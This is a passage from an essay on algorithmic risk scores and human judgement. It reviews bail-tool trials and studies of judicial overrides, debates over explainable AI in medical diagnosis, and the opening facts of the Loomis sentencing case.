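Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked how many of 62 bail judges did worse than a risk tool would have done alone. They first tried the most and least favourable assumptions about how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which gave answers ranging from 0% to 98% of the judges.

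The judge's decision can also change the outcome, whereas a biopsy doesn't affect whether a mole is malignant. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Triage Score* with cash bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail before trial. Some defendants would be rearrested whether or not the judge required bail, and others would not be rearrested in either case. For a third group, bail prevents a crime. For a fourth, it leads to a crime, perhaps because a defendant loses his job while he is in jail.

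A risk score doesn't distinguish defendants whose risk bail would reduce from those whose risk it wouldn't. Suppose two men each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Bail would cut the first man's chance to 10% and leave the second man's unchanged. The judge has much more reason to require bail from the first man, but both get the same score because the score only predicts what happens without bail.

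Judges may also have lawful aims besides prediction. Bail is the simplest case, since in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. At sentencing, judges have several aims that are hard to measure, such as balancing retribution and mercy, an example given in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*. The 21-year-old defendant's age raises his new-arrest score, but a sentencing judge may think it makes him less to blame. If she gives him a shorter sentence than his score suggests, she may still agree completely with the score.

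Accuracy is hard to measure at sentencing, as Angelova and colleagues explain, citing Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's work on risk scores there. The best evidence about whether scores improve judges' decisions therefore comes from bail.

### One judge in Wisconsin

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers ran a randomised trial of the PSA, the pretrial checklist, in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, describes it as the first real-world experiment of its kind on algorithmic risk scores and judges. In a random half of cases, the judge received the PSA scores and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no upfront payment. In the other half, the judge decided without the scores or recommendation.

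Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use random assignment to get around the selective labels problem. Suppose each half contains 1,000 defendants. Without the PSA, the judge releases 600 people who stay out of trouble and 150 who are rearrested. With it, the judge releases 610 who stay out of trouble and 130 who are rearrested. Because assignment is random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so if the judge releases ten more of them with the PSA, ten fewer must face unnecessary bail. The judge also releases 20 fewer people who are rearrested, so the PSA prevents 30 mistakes, though the total number of mistakes is unknown.

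This calculation assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so the researchers didn't tell defendants whether the judge had received it.

In the real data, which covered 1,891 first arrests, the PSA made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. But the judge agreed with its recommendations 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing them. The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the PSA, according to the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' preprint (2024). So the PSA changed which defendants had to pay, with little effect on the total number.

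The judge may have learned little from the PSA, since a judge with the file may already know most of the facts behind the scores. The PSA may also have informed some decisions and worsened others. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, but a tool that changes so few decisions can't improve accuracy by much, and the trial could easily have missed a small gain. They also used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method.

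They then asked what would have happened if the court had always followed the PSA. No cases in the trial were decided that way, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results. Even so, the PSA alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The researchers also weighed unnecessary bail against releasing someone who is rearrested, at ratios from 1 to 100 up to 100 to 1, and the evidence did not favour the PSA over the judge at any ratio. It clearly favoured the judge when unnecessary bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as the other mistake. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

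These results don't show that the judge was better at distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. The PSA recommended cash bail for more than a third of defendants, while the judge required it for a quarter. A harsher rule will usually produce more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants by risk just as accurately.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the analysis is also limited to one judge. Another judge might have relied more on the PSA, or not read it.

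### Harsher judges in Utah

Imai and colleagues report a newer trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there made their first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. The file contained the charges, a sworn statement by the police officer, any criminal history the judge chose to look up and, in half the cases, the PSA report. The researchers obtained the same material, so they know much more than researchers usually do about the information each judge had.

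The Utah judges were harsher than the PSA, while the Wisconsin judge was more lenient. The table shows the share of defendants from whom judges required cash bail, calculated from the two research groups' published figures.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, PSA recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Wisconsin, PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Utah, PSA recommended release | 80% | 72% |
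| Utah, PSA did not recommend release | 85% | 84% |

In Wisconsin the recommendation affected decisions in both directions. In Utah only lenient recommendations affected them, though judges there already required bail from so many of the other defendants that the PSA could not have increased the number much.

Even the Utah judges who saw the PSA rejected most of its recommendations to release, and they may have had some reason to. In cases where the judge had not seen the PSA but it would have recommended release, 9.8% of the people released were rearrested within two years, compared with 14.0% of those required to post bail. The judges seem to have noticed something in the files related to risk. But the PSA recommends release for people with a range of scores, so the judges may only have noticed longer criminal records, which the PSA had already counted. Bail may also have affected how the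 defendants behaved.

Whether the PSA improved the Utah decisions depends on how harmful one thinks bail is. Imai and colleagues calculated the results under many assumptions about the harm of bail, the harm of a new crime, and how much a judge should regret jailing someone unnecessarily. Decisions made with the PSA tended to be better when bail was assumed to be very harmful, because the PSA made judges more lenient. Under other assumptions the comparison was unclear. The harm can be large, since *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* cites an estimate that detained defendants lose about $30,000 in earnings and government benefits.

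Neither trial can show which part of the PSA report changed the judges' minds. A judge who distrusts risk scores might still learn from the report that a man had missed court twice, so the report could inform her even if the score did not.

### A recommendation without a new score

Judges in Kentucky could already see risk scores when, in June 2011, they began to receive explicit recommendations as well. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a short summary of the research, judges received recommendations only for defendants whose scores were below a cut-off. A researcher could therefore separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score by comparing cases that got a recommendation with cases that didn't, because judges had seen scores in both.

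Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges' decisions changed even though the predictions did not.

Albright suggests that the recommendations shielded judges from some of the blame for mistakes. If a judge releases a man on her own initiative and he commits a robbery, people may blame her, but she can point to the recommendation if the official tool favored release. In McLaughlin and Spiess's theory, a similar concern makes judges harsher, because they jail people to avoid making a mistake against advice.

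If Albright is right, the recommendation caused these decisions without informing the judges, since it protected them from blame without changing what they believed about the defendants. But the recommendation may also have helped some judges understand the score. A judge who didn't know whether a score was worrying could learn from the recommendation that it wasn't, and release the defendant because she now thought he was safe. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how risky the judges thought defendants were before and after June 2011, which court records don't contain.

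Elections provide more evidence that fear of blame affects how judges use these tools. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed.

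A risk score doesn't become more accurate as an election approaches, so greater accuracy can't be why the judges followed it more. They may still have used it as evidence. A judge who has decided to be tougher for a few weeks has to choose whom to be tougher on, and she might sensibly choose the people she believes are most dangerous, based partly on their scores. In that case, the score helped her decide whom to detain, even though she detained more people because of the election.

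### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

The largest of these studies, by Angelova and colleagues, examines overrides, in which judges go against a tool's recommendation. It covers 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own tool gave each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of new criminal activity. It recommended detaining defendants who scored 6 for new criminal activity.

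Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Earlier work by Stevenson, by Stevenson and Doleac, and by Albright also found frequent overrides.

A judge might override the tool only because she is more lenient than the people who set its cut-off. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so if released, her overrides made her decisions less accurate.

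The 80 people with the lowest scores will include some whom the judge jailed, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, which let the researchers estimate the missing outcomes by comparing judges. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the defendants below a certain score, and 14% of those released get into trouble. A more lenient judge releases 90% of a similar group, and 16% of those released get into trouble. If the pattern continues, a judge who released everyone would see about 18% get into trouble. The estimate is accurate only if the pattern does continue, but many judges released nearly everyone below most cut-offs, so the researchers seldom had to extrapolate far.

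Overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have improved their results by choosing their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the version they later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

This seems to contradict the Wisconsin trial, in which the judge did better than the PSA. The studies used different tools in different places, and the Wisconsin judge may have been unusually good. The comparisons also differed. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with a tool that required bail more often than the judge did, while Angelova and colleagues made their tool as lenient as each judge. The PSA could have done worse than the judge because of the county's threshold, even if it would have done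 better when made equally lenient.

The skilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement, but they were as lenient on average, had similar experience and politics, and overrode the tool about as often. A court therefore couldn't identify its good judges by counting overrides. A rule against overrides would stop the other judges from doing harm, but it would also stop the best ones from improving on the tool.

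### Ignored or rejected

Judges can take the scores into account even if they often override them. In the same city, the release rate fell by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, even though judges still released more than half of the people the tool recommended detaining. At least some judges must have read the report or been told the result.

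A judge can also learn from a score and still go against it. Suppose she thinks a defendant has a 50% chance of getting into trouble, and she detains anyone above 30%. A low score lowers her estimate to 40%. She still detains him, and a researcher records an override. The score changed her belief but not her decision, so it did not inform the decision. If the score had been low enough, she would have released him, so she was using it as evidence. A colleague who never opened the report would have detained him too, and the court's records would look the same for both judges.

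Researchers can tell such judges apart over many cases by checking whether their decisions change when the score does. If a judge ignores the report, her decisions will be related to the score only because she and the tool use some of the same facts. In a randomised trial, she will agree with the score equally often whether or not she receives the report. The Wisconsin judge's 5.6-point increase in agreement is evidence that the judge did not ignore the reports, but it is an average. The judge may have given every score a little weight, or read a few reports closely and ignored the rest.

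People also ignore tools for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy. Some police officers disregard a program's predictions of where crime will occur, and some have interfered with the antennae on their patrol cars so that managers can't listen to them. An officer who resents being watched may learn nothing from even an excellent prediction, only because he refuses to use it.

An AI system can also help a judge without influencing her decision. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes an experiment with JudgeGPT, an assistant based on the now outdated GPT-4. Training made judges more likely to decide cases themselves and use the assistant only to write up their reasoning. A judge who works this way may save a lot of time, but the assistant's output neither informs nor causes her decision, because she has already made it.

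### Four reasons for an override

A judge may override a score because she has better information, has a different aim, is inconsistent, or is biased. Any of these can lead to the same decision about the same defendant.

Suppose the tool recommends releasing a man and the judge detains him. She may have read in the file that he threatened a witness. She may think his risk is no higher than the tool's estimate, but be less willing to accept it. She may have detained him because she had just heard an upsetting case, or because he is Black.

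To test whether judges had better information than the tool, Angelova and colleagues built a second program that predicted each judge's release decisions using only the facts the original tool used. If a judge does better than this imitation of her, the other information she uses must be helping. The skilled judges did better than their imitations, and the others did worse. The researchers conclude that the skilled judges used helpful facts the tool lacked, while the others mostly added noise.

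In a survey, the two groups of judges said they used the tool's factors in similar ways. The skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. These answers fit the records, although what people say in a survey may differ from what they do in court. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings from pretrial officers, which predicted more.

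Public officials in other services may have more private information than a bail judge does. A worker on a child maltreatment hotline may have spoken to a neighbour for ten minutes, whereas the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from a report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. De-Arteaga and colleagues, cited in Lai and colleagues' survey, studied one such hotline, where a model helps call workers identify high-risk cases. There is some evidence that overriding models in child welfare improves accuracy and reduces racial disparities.

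Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate removes differences in leniency but not differences in aims, which are harder to detect. A judge who worries about violence and cares little about missed court dates could look unskilled if researchers count both equally. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis for each kind of misconduct separately and for different groups of defendants, and got similar results, so different aims probably don't explain most of the bad overrides in their data. The same checks would be much less convincing at sentencing, where a judge may lawfully be merciful to someone she expects to reoffend. Researchers studying sentencing would do better to ask judges for an estimate of risk as well as a sentence. If a judge's estimate agrees with the score but her sentence doesn't, she is probably pursuing another aim.

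The clearest evidence of inconsistency comes from events that should make no difference. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain people with low risk scores, even though such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant. The misconduct rate among the people they released didn't detectably change. The skilled judges reacted less. A risk score could be useful here even if it contains no fact the judge lacks, because such a case doesn't raise other defendants' scores.

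Some of that inconsistency may also be bias. The reaction was strongest toward defendants who resembled the people typically arrested for serious violent crimes, so an irrelevant case harmed some groups more than others. In some places, judges' overrides of risk tools have disadvantaged Black or older defendants.

*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* uses a test for bias named after the economist Gary Becker. If a judge applies the same standard to everyone, the riskiest white defendants she is willing to release should be about as likely to get into trouble as the riskiest Black defendants she is willing to release. If 30% of those white defendants get into trouble and only 20% of the Black defendants do, she has been holding Black defendants to a stricter standard. Comparing everyone she released would be misleading, because one group might contain more people with very low risks. Researchers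 need to find the borderline cases, and random assignment of defendants to judges helps, because a defendant whom a lenient judge would release and a strict one would jail is close to the border.

The test can show that a judge holds Black defendants to a stricter standard in practice, but not why. She may dislike them, or she may overestimate how dangerous they are. An accurate risk score could correct the overestimate if she took it seriously, but a judge who wants to treat Black defendants more harshly can believe the score and detain them anyway.

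## What an explanation adds

Many of the radiologists and judges in these studies had good information and used it badly. The radiologists counted the same shadow twice, and most bail judges did worse than the risk tool when they overrode it. Having the tool explain its output is an obvious remedy, but people use "explanation" for several different things, and some of them give a doctor no information about her patient.

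### Four answers to "why?"

Suppose the mole program prints "Malignancy chance = 73%" and the patient asks why. His doctor could answer in at least four ways:

- She could describe how the program calculated the number. It turned the photograph into a list of numbers, multiplied and added them using certain weights, and ended with 0.73.
- She could say which parts of the picture moved the number. The ragged edge raised it most, and the dark colour raised it somewhat less.
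- She could give reasons to believe that the mole is malignant. Melanomas often have ragged edges, and this mole has grown since the spring.
- She could describe how the company tested the program. It compared the scores with biopsies, and about 73 of every 100 moles with this score were malignant.

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can write out its calculation in full. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) conclude in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable. On one standard account, we explain an event by deducing it from a law and some facts. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract steel and someone has brought a magnet close. If we replace the law with a hundred smaller laws that together imply it, the deduction is just as valid. Complexity therefore makes an explanation harder to understand, but it is still an explanation.

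That may be right about the word, but it won't help the patient. Cappelen and Dever imagine a woman called Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. The bank shows her a diagram of ten layers of neurons with about 150,000 connections, then lets her watch the network turn her data into the score. She still wants to know whether the problem was her income, her late card payments, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

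*Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) argues that the right kind of explanation depends on what a person wants to do. An engineer who has to repair the program needs to know how it works inside. A doctor needs to know what its output is for and when it performs well. Someone affected by the output needs to know what would have changed it, and can learn this without knowing how the program does the calculation. For instance, they could know that a program turns *x* and *y* into *x*² − *y*² without knowing whether it squares the numbers and subtracts, or multiplies *x* + *y* by *x* − *y*.

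This division suits Lucie better than it suits the patient. She could pay off her credit card and apply again. The patient would gain nothing by smoothing the edge of his mole to get a lower score, because he wants to know whether he has cancer. His doctor may also need more than Zhou and Danks allow her, because she can't tell from a program's general record whether this output is one of its mistakes.

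### Explanations made afterwards

Engineers usually explain a network's output by running a second, simpler calculation afterwards. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME finds a simple weighted sum that gives the same answer as the network in one case, and presents the weights as the explanation. Because the network itself isn't a simple weighted sum, weights that match its score for one patient's mole may not match its score for the next patient's. Babic and colleagues call this kind of explanation a rationalization of the output.

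SHAP divides a score among the features behind it, using a method from game theory for sharing a joint bill. Suppose the program gives a score of 13% to a pale, smooth mole, 33% to a dark, smooth one, 43% to a pale, ragged one and 73% to a dark, ragged one. Dark colour adds 20 points if we count it before the ragged edge and 30 if we count it after, so its share is the average, 25. The ragged edge adds 30 points if we count it first and 40 if we count it second, so its share is 35. The two shares and the original 13 add up to the dark, ragged mole's score of 73.

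A doctor could easily misread these figures. If the mole had been pale, the score would have been 30 points lower, not 25 as she might think. The 35 points measure only how the network reacts to ragged edges, but she might take them as a measure of how dangerous ragged edges are. If the network had learned to react to purple ink, SHAP would give the ink a share as well.

For medical images, the explanation is often a heat map that colours the areas that most influenced the output. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, point out that such a map gives a doctor little reason to accept an output she disagrees with, even if the highlighted areas seem relevant. The map doesn't show which feature of an area affected the output. If it highlights the left edge of a mole, it could look the same whether the edge's shape raised the score or a small scar beside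 it did.

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, doubts that anyone can tell whether such explanations are correct. A biopsy can prove that the program was wrong about a mole, but no similar test exists for its explanation. Robbins compares this to being told that a German phrase means "have a nice day", which we can't check without knowing German.

This seems too pessimistic, because we could watch how Germans respond to the phrase. Similarly, if a heat map suggests that a ruler raised the score, an engineer can remove the ruler from the picture and run the program again. Janizek and colleagues did something similar when they drew purple dots on pictures of skin to confirm that ink affected a model's output. But each experiment tests only one claim about the program, and a doctor with a full waiting room won't have time to run any.

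Even an unreliable explanation may be useful to researchers. Robbins accepts that one could suggest an unknown sign of skin cancer, which doctors could then test on other patients. Tschandl and colleagues didn't need a perfect explanation of their network to teach students about sun damage, because they could check the idea against the students' diagnoses.

### What a professional could do with one

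Perhaps the best argument for giving doctors explanations is that they help doctors avoid counting the same evidence twice. When a program flags a mole that a doctor was already worried about because it was dark, the flag may be based on the same colour or on something she missed. The flag looks the same in both cases, so she can't know how far to change her mind unless she knows what it was based on.

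An explanation could also help her notice an error, for example if the heat map highlights a ruler. And it could help her justify her decision to the patient, who might reply that the edge looks ragged only because he scratched it.

Defendants have a similar interest. Buijsman (2026) notes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that a person can accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning. A defendant might admit that he missed a court date but argue that it should count for little because he was in hospital. He can make that argument about the PSA, since anyone can look up how many points a missed date adds, but it would be much harder to make about COMPAS, whose weights are secret.

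Some philosophers think people should have this opportunity even if it never changes the result. Buijsman cites Kate Vredenburgh, who bases a right to explanations on people's right to speak up for their own interests. Buijsman also cites Chan, who argues that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis to respect a patient's dignity and autonomy.

LIME and SHAP may not provide what these philosophers want. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that to explain someone's reasons for a decision, one must be able to say why that person thought those reasons favoured it. This assumes a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns, which a network does not have. The paper concludes that these methods are better understood as giving causes, and warns that users who mistake causes for reasons may rely on the tool too much.

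The explanation "The ragged edge raised the score by 35 points" gives a cause of the score. The edge is also a reason to suspect that the mole is cancerous, but only because ragged edges are more common in cancers, which the doctor knows from her medical training. The explanation can still inform her by making her look at the edge again. If she sees that it is ragged, she has learned something about the mole that she could defend without mentioning the program.

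### Whether accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London thinks it is wrong to give up accuracy for explanations. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" (quoted by Hatherley and colleagues), because patients may die of diseases that a more accurate model would have found. He thinks that when we are ill, we care more about whether a treatment works than whether our doctor knows how it works.

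Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reach a similar conclusion from reliabilism but, as Buijsman explains, they require more than a good test result. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts have good reason to think that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality. This requirement is easy to apply when the program's only input is irrelevant. It is harder to apply to a picture of a mole, which may contain both a ragged edge and a ruler, because someone has to find out which of them the program uses.

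London's argument is strongest if explainable models are less accurate. Zhou and Danks give an argument for thinking so, though they don't accept its conclusion. The models people can understand are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can't be more accurate than the best model overall, but it could be equally accurate. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The trade-off may be worse for photographs, since Babic and colleagues say simple models are hard to build for images and text.

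Hatherley and colleagues argue that doctors can be justified in preferring a model they understand even when it is less accurate. Suppose there are 100 cancers that doctors would miss on their own. An opaque program flags 90 of them, but the doctors distrust it and act on only 60% of its correct warnings, so they find 54. A simpler program flags 80, and the doctors act on 75% of its correct warnings because they can see what each warning is based on, so they find 60.

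With real numbers, the opaque program could easily do better, and doctors might also act on more false alarms from a program they find easy to understand. But the example is still a reply to London's charge of prejudice, because a preference for explanations isn't a prejudice if it leads to better decisions. Whether it does depends on doctors as well as programs.

Hatherley and colleagues also mention interviews in which pathologists disagreed about what a program was for. Some wanted it to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas for them to examine. One said that for this purpose it "doesn't have to be very accurate". A pathologist who uses a program this way needs to understand why it marked an area more than she needs it to be right every time.

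Buijsman tries to persuade people who, like London, care mainly about outcomes. He describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. People who had advice from a program that was 86% accurate were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people who had no advice. When people with advice disagreed with the program, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

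A more accurate program can make decisions worse. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with a program's help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate program spent less time on the task and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. Both experiments show that an accurate program isn't enough for accurate decisions, but neither shows that explanations would have helped. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque program leads to better outcomes despite these problems, someone who cares only about outcomes has no objection to it.

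### Whether anyone needs to look inside

Cappelen and Dever think the demand for explanation depends on the tool's output having content. If SmartCredit says Lucie is a high risk, she is entitled to a justification of that claim. If it hasn't said anything, there is nothing to justify. They add that the reasons in a justification must also have content, although they acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what reasons are.

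This argument applies to the program's claim but not to the doctor's. Suppose a program's only output is a red light, which means nothing. When the light comes on, the doctor tells her patient that he probably has cancer. She has made a claim, and he can reasonably ask her to justify it even though the light has no content. She might answer that most moles that set off the light turn out to be malignant.

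Cappelen and Dever also argue that we don't need to know a system's internal structure to explain its decisions, because people justified their own decisions for thousands of years without knowing anything about the networks in their brains. They find it "exceedingly tempting" to go further and conclude that the structure is irrelevant. If it is, engineers who try to make networks explainable by studying their insides are making a mistake.

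Evidence can be relevant to a judgement even if people have long made that judgement without it. Doctors diagnosed broken legs for thousands of years without X-rays, but an X-ray is still relevant to whether a leg is broken. We also use facts about people's brains when we have them. If a scan shows that a stroke has damaged a consultant's colour vision, we give less weight to her statement that a mole is evenly brown, however sincere she is.

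People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Zerilli and colleagues, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, observe that people often mistake their real motives and invent reasons afterwards. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that it can be rational to trust scientists who classify things by eye, even though nobody can guarantee that they used only relevant features, because irrelevant ones can influence them unconsciously. If so, a program's opacity isn't enough by itself to make trusting it irrational.

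But a dermatologist's reasons have advantages over a program's. If she says the ragged edge worried her, a colleague can ask whether a smooth edge would have changed her mind and what else she considered. She is also explaining a diagnosis she made herself. LIME explains a score that a different calculation produced, so we need some way to check that the explanation matches that calculation.

Looking inside the network is one way to check. Buijsman describes work at the AI company Anthropic that isolates the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviour. Researchers can change the behaviour by altering those parts, though not always in the way they intend. Suppose an engineer found that one part of the mole network became active whenever a picture contained purple ink, and that switching it off reduced the score from 73% to 20%. She would have learned from the network's structure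 that the score was mostly a reaction to ink.

Cappelen and Dever could reply that she had to compare pictures with and without ink to find out what that part responded to. That is true, and it supports their view that content depends on connections with the outside world. Internal structure therefore isn't sufficient for an explanation, but it can still be relevant.

Babic and colleagues also think we can do without an explanation of how a program works inside, but they compare programs to trial judges. An American appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether there were legal errors, and doesn't usually try to discover what really motivated the decision. Babic and colleagues propose that we can likewise trust a program we don't understand if it is reliable and we can justify using it, which mainly means justifying how its use distributes benefits and harms.

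One of their examples shows why we might want more. They imagine a simple algorithm for allocating donated organs that uses all the right factors, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't always make people trust it, but people who understood this one would be right not to trust it. If few patients drove red sports cars, someone who looked only at the overall results might never notice the problem.

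### Whether explanations help people spot mistakes

An explanation helps a doctor decide whether to believe an output only if explanations of wrong outputs tend to look different from explanations of right ones. Suppose 80% of a program's outputs are right, and its heat map highlights the mole, rather than the skin around it, for 90% of the right outputs and 85% of the wrong ones. A doctor who sees the mole highlighted should raise her confidence in the output only from 80% to 81%.

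If the map highlighted the mole for 90% of the right outputs but only 30% of the wrong ones, the doctor should raise her confidence to 92% when it highlights the mole and lower it to 36% when it highlights the surrounding skin. She can't tell from a single map which of these two programs she has. If the first program's map makes her much more confident, it has changed her belief without justifying the change.

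Experiments suggest that this often happens. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by Gajos and Mamykina in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. The researchers thought participants hadn't paid attention to the explanations. According to other studies that Miller cites, people who do pay attention tend to think they understand the explanation and become overconfident, even when it contains no useful information.

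Expertise in machine learning may not solve the problem. Robbins describes a study in which people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning classified cases, some with SHAP explanations and some without. The explanations confused them and did not improve their performance.

Buijsman reviews several more experiments in which people saw which features had mattered, or what change to the input would have changed the output. These explanations made little or no difference to how well people used the tool, and did not help them predict what it would do with a new case. Buijsman infers that the explanations hadn't made the tools easier to understand, so the experiments are weak evidence about the effects of real understanding. This inference is reasonable because predicting new cases tests understanding separately from how well people use the tool. But it also means that these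 experiments provide no evidence that explanations help.

Some explanations have worked better. In two experiments Buijsman cites, people given explanations designed to make the program's answers easier to check relied less on wrong answers and did better overall. In an experiment by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only the answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it when it became less accurate.

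An explanation has to help people check the particular claim that might be wrong. Seeing the steps often makes the answer to a puzzle easy to check. A diagnosis of a mole is harder to check, because a doctor can confirm that the mole's edge is ragged without knowing whether it is malignant. She could get more from two dated photographs showing that the mole has doubled in size since March, because she can see the change herself and knows why it matters. The similar pictures that Tschandl and colleagues showed people were also easy to look at, but they didn't improve accuracy.

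Most of this evidence comes from members of the public. A dermatologist may know enough to be suspicious of a heat map that would satisfy a volunteer, in which case explanations would help her more. Or she may be more confident that she can make sense of a map that means nothing. To find out, researchers would have to show dermatologists both right and wrong outputs, with and without explanations, and count how many of each they accepted. If explanations made the dermatologists accept more of both, the dermatologists would have gained confidence without getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

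### Evidence without a recommendation

Buijsman thinks hospitals can use some programs they can't explain, but should avoid those whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, because they leave the doctor with nothing to do but check the answer. If a program labels a mole "malignant" and she agrees because of its track record, she can't explain the diagnosis without explaining the program. But if it only measures how much the mole has grown, she can use the measurement in her own reasoning and explain that reasoning.

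Miller has a more detailed proposal. He imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller described them during a talk, more than 100 people preferred Prudence and three preferred Bluster. Most decision tools, like Bluster, recommend an answer and then give reasons for it, which is little help to a doctor who wants to know whether there is a good case for a different one.

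A doctor using a tool like Prudence would name the diagnoses she was considering, and the tool would show the evidence for and against each. Miller bases this on research showing that experts use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few, then look for evidence about each. Good decision-makers look for evidence against their favourite as well as for it. A recommendation can interrupt this process by fixing their attention on one answer.

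For example, a specialist might think there is a 20% chance that a mole is malignant, which is odds of 1 to 4. The tool reports that the mole has a ragged edge, which is three times as common in malignant moles as in harmless ones, and an even colour, which is half as common. If these two signs are independent, the odds become 3 to 8, or about 27%. But if she had already noticed the edge before she arrived at 20%, she can ignore it and lower her estimate to 11%. She couldn't make this correction if the tool gave her only a single score.

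The approach might also help a judge who is afraid of going against a tool's advice and being wrong. If the tool shows her that a defendant has a pending charge but has never missed a court date, and makes no recommendation, she can release him without overruling it.

Miller cites mostly indirect evidence for the proposal. Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think harder about a recommendation, such as having them decide before they saw it. These methods slightly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but they made no significant difference to overall performance. Participants liked them least despite the reduction in over-reliance, which is a reason not to infer much from the popularity of Prudence.

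Miller intends the approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. A dermatologist with a difficult case might have that time, but the bail judges who held hearings of less than five minutes probably didn't.

Leaving out the recommendation may also leave out useful information. The program that Agarwal and colleagues tested was more accurate than most radiologists. Some of a network's accuracy may come from patterns that nobody can name, and a list of named signs would omit them. The designers could add the network's overall estimate to the list, but then a busy doctor might read only the estimate.

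## Where the law requires a professional to judge for themselves

In some settings, the law expects doctors and judges to be able to reach their own judgement, even though a busy doctor who reads only a program's overall estimate may be using her time sensibly. Lawmakers and courts can't observe a professional's beliefs any better than researchers can, so they have had to test for something else.

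### What the court decided in Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him a high risk for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report also warned that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor asked the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence.

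The judge ruled out probation. He cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his past behaviour under supervision and the risk scores, and told Loomis that his history and the scores suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The sentences totalled 11 years, six in prison and five under supervision outside it.

Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

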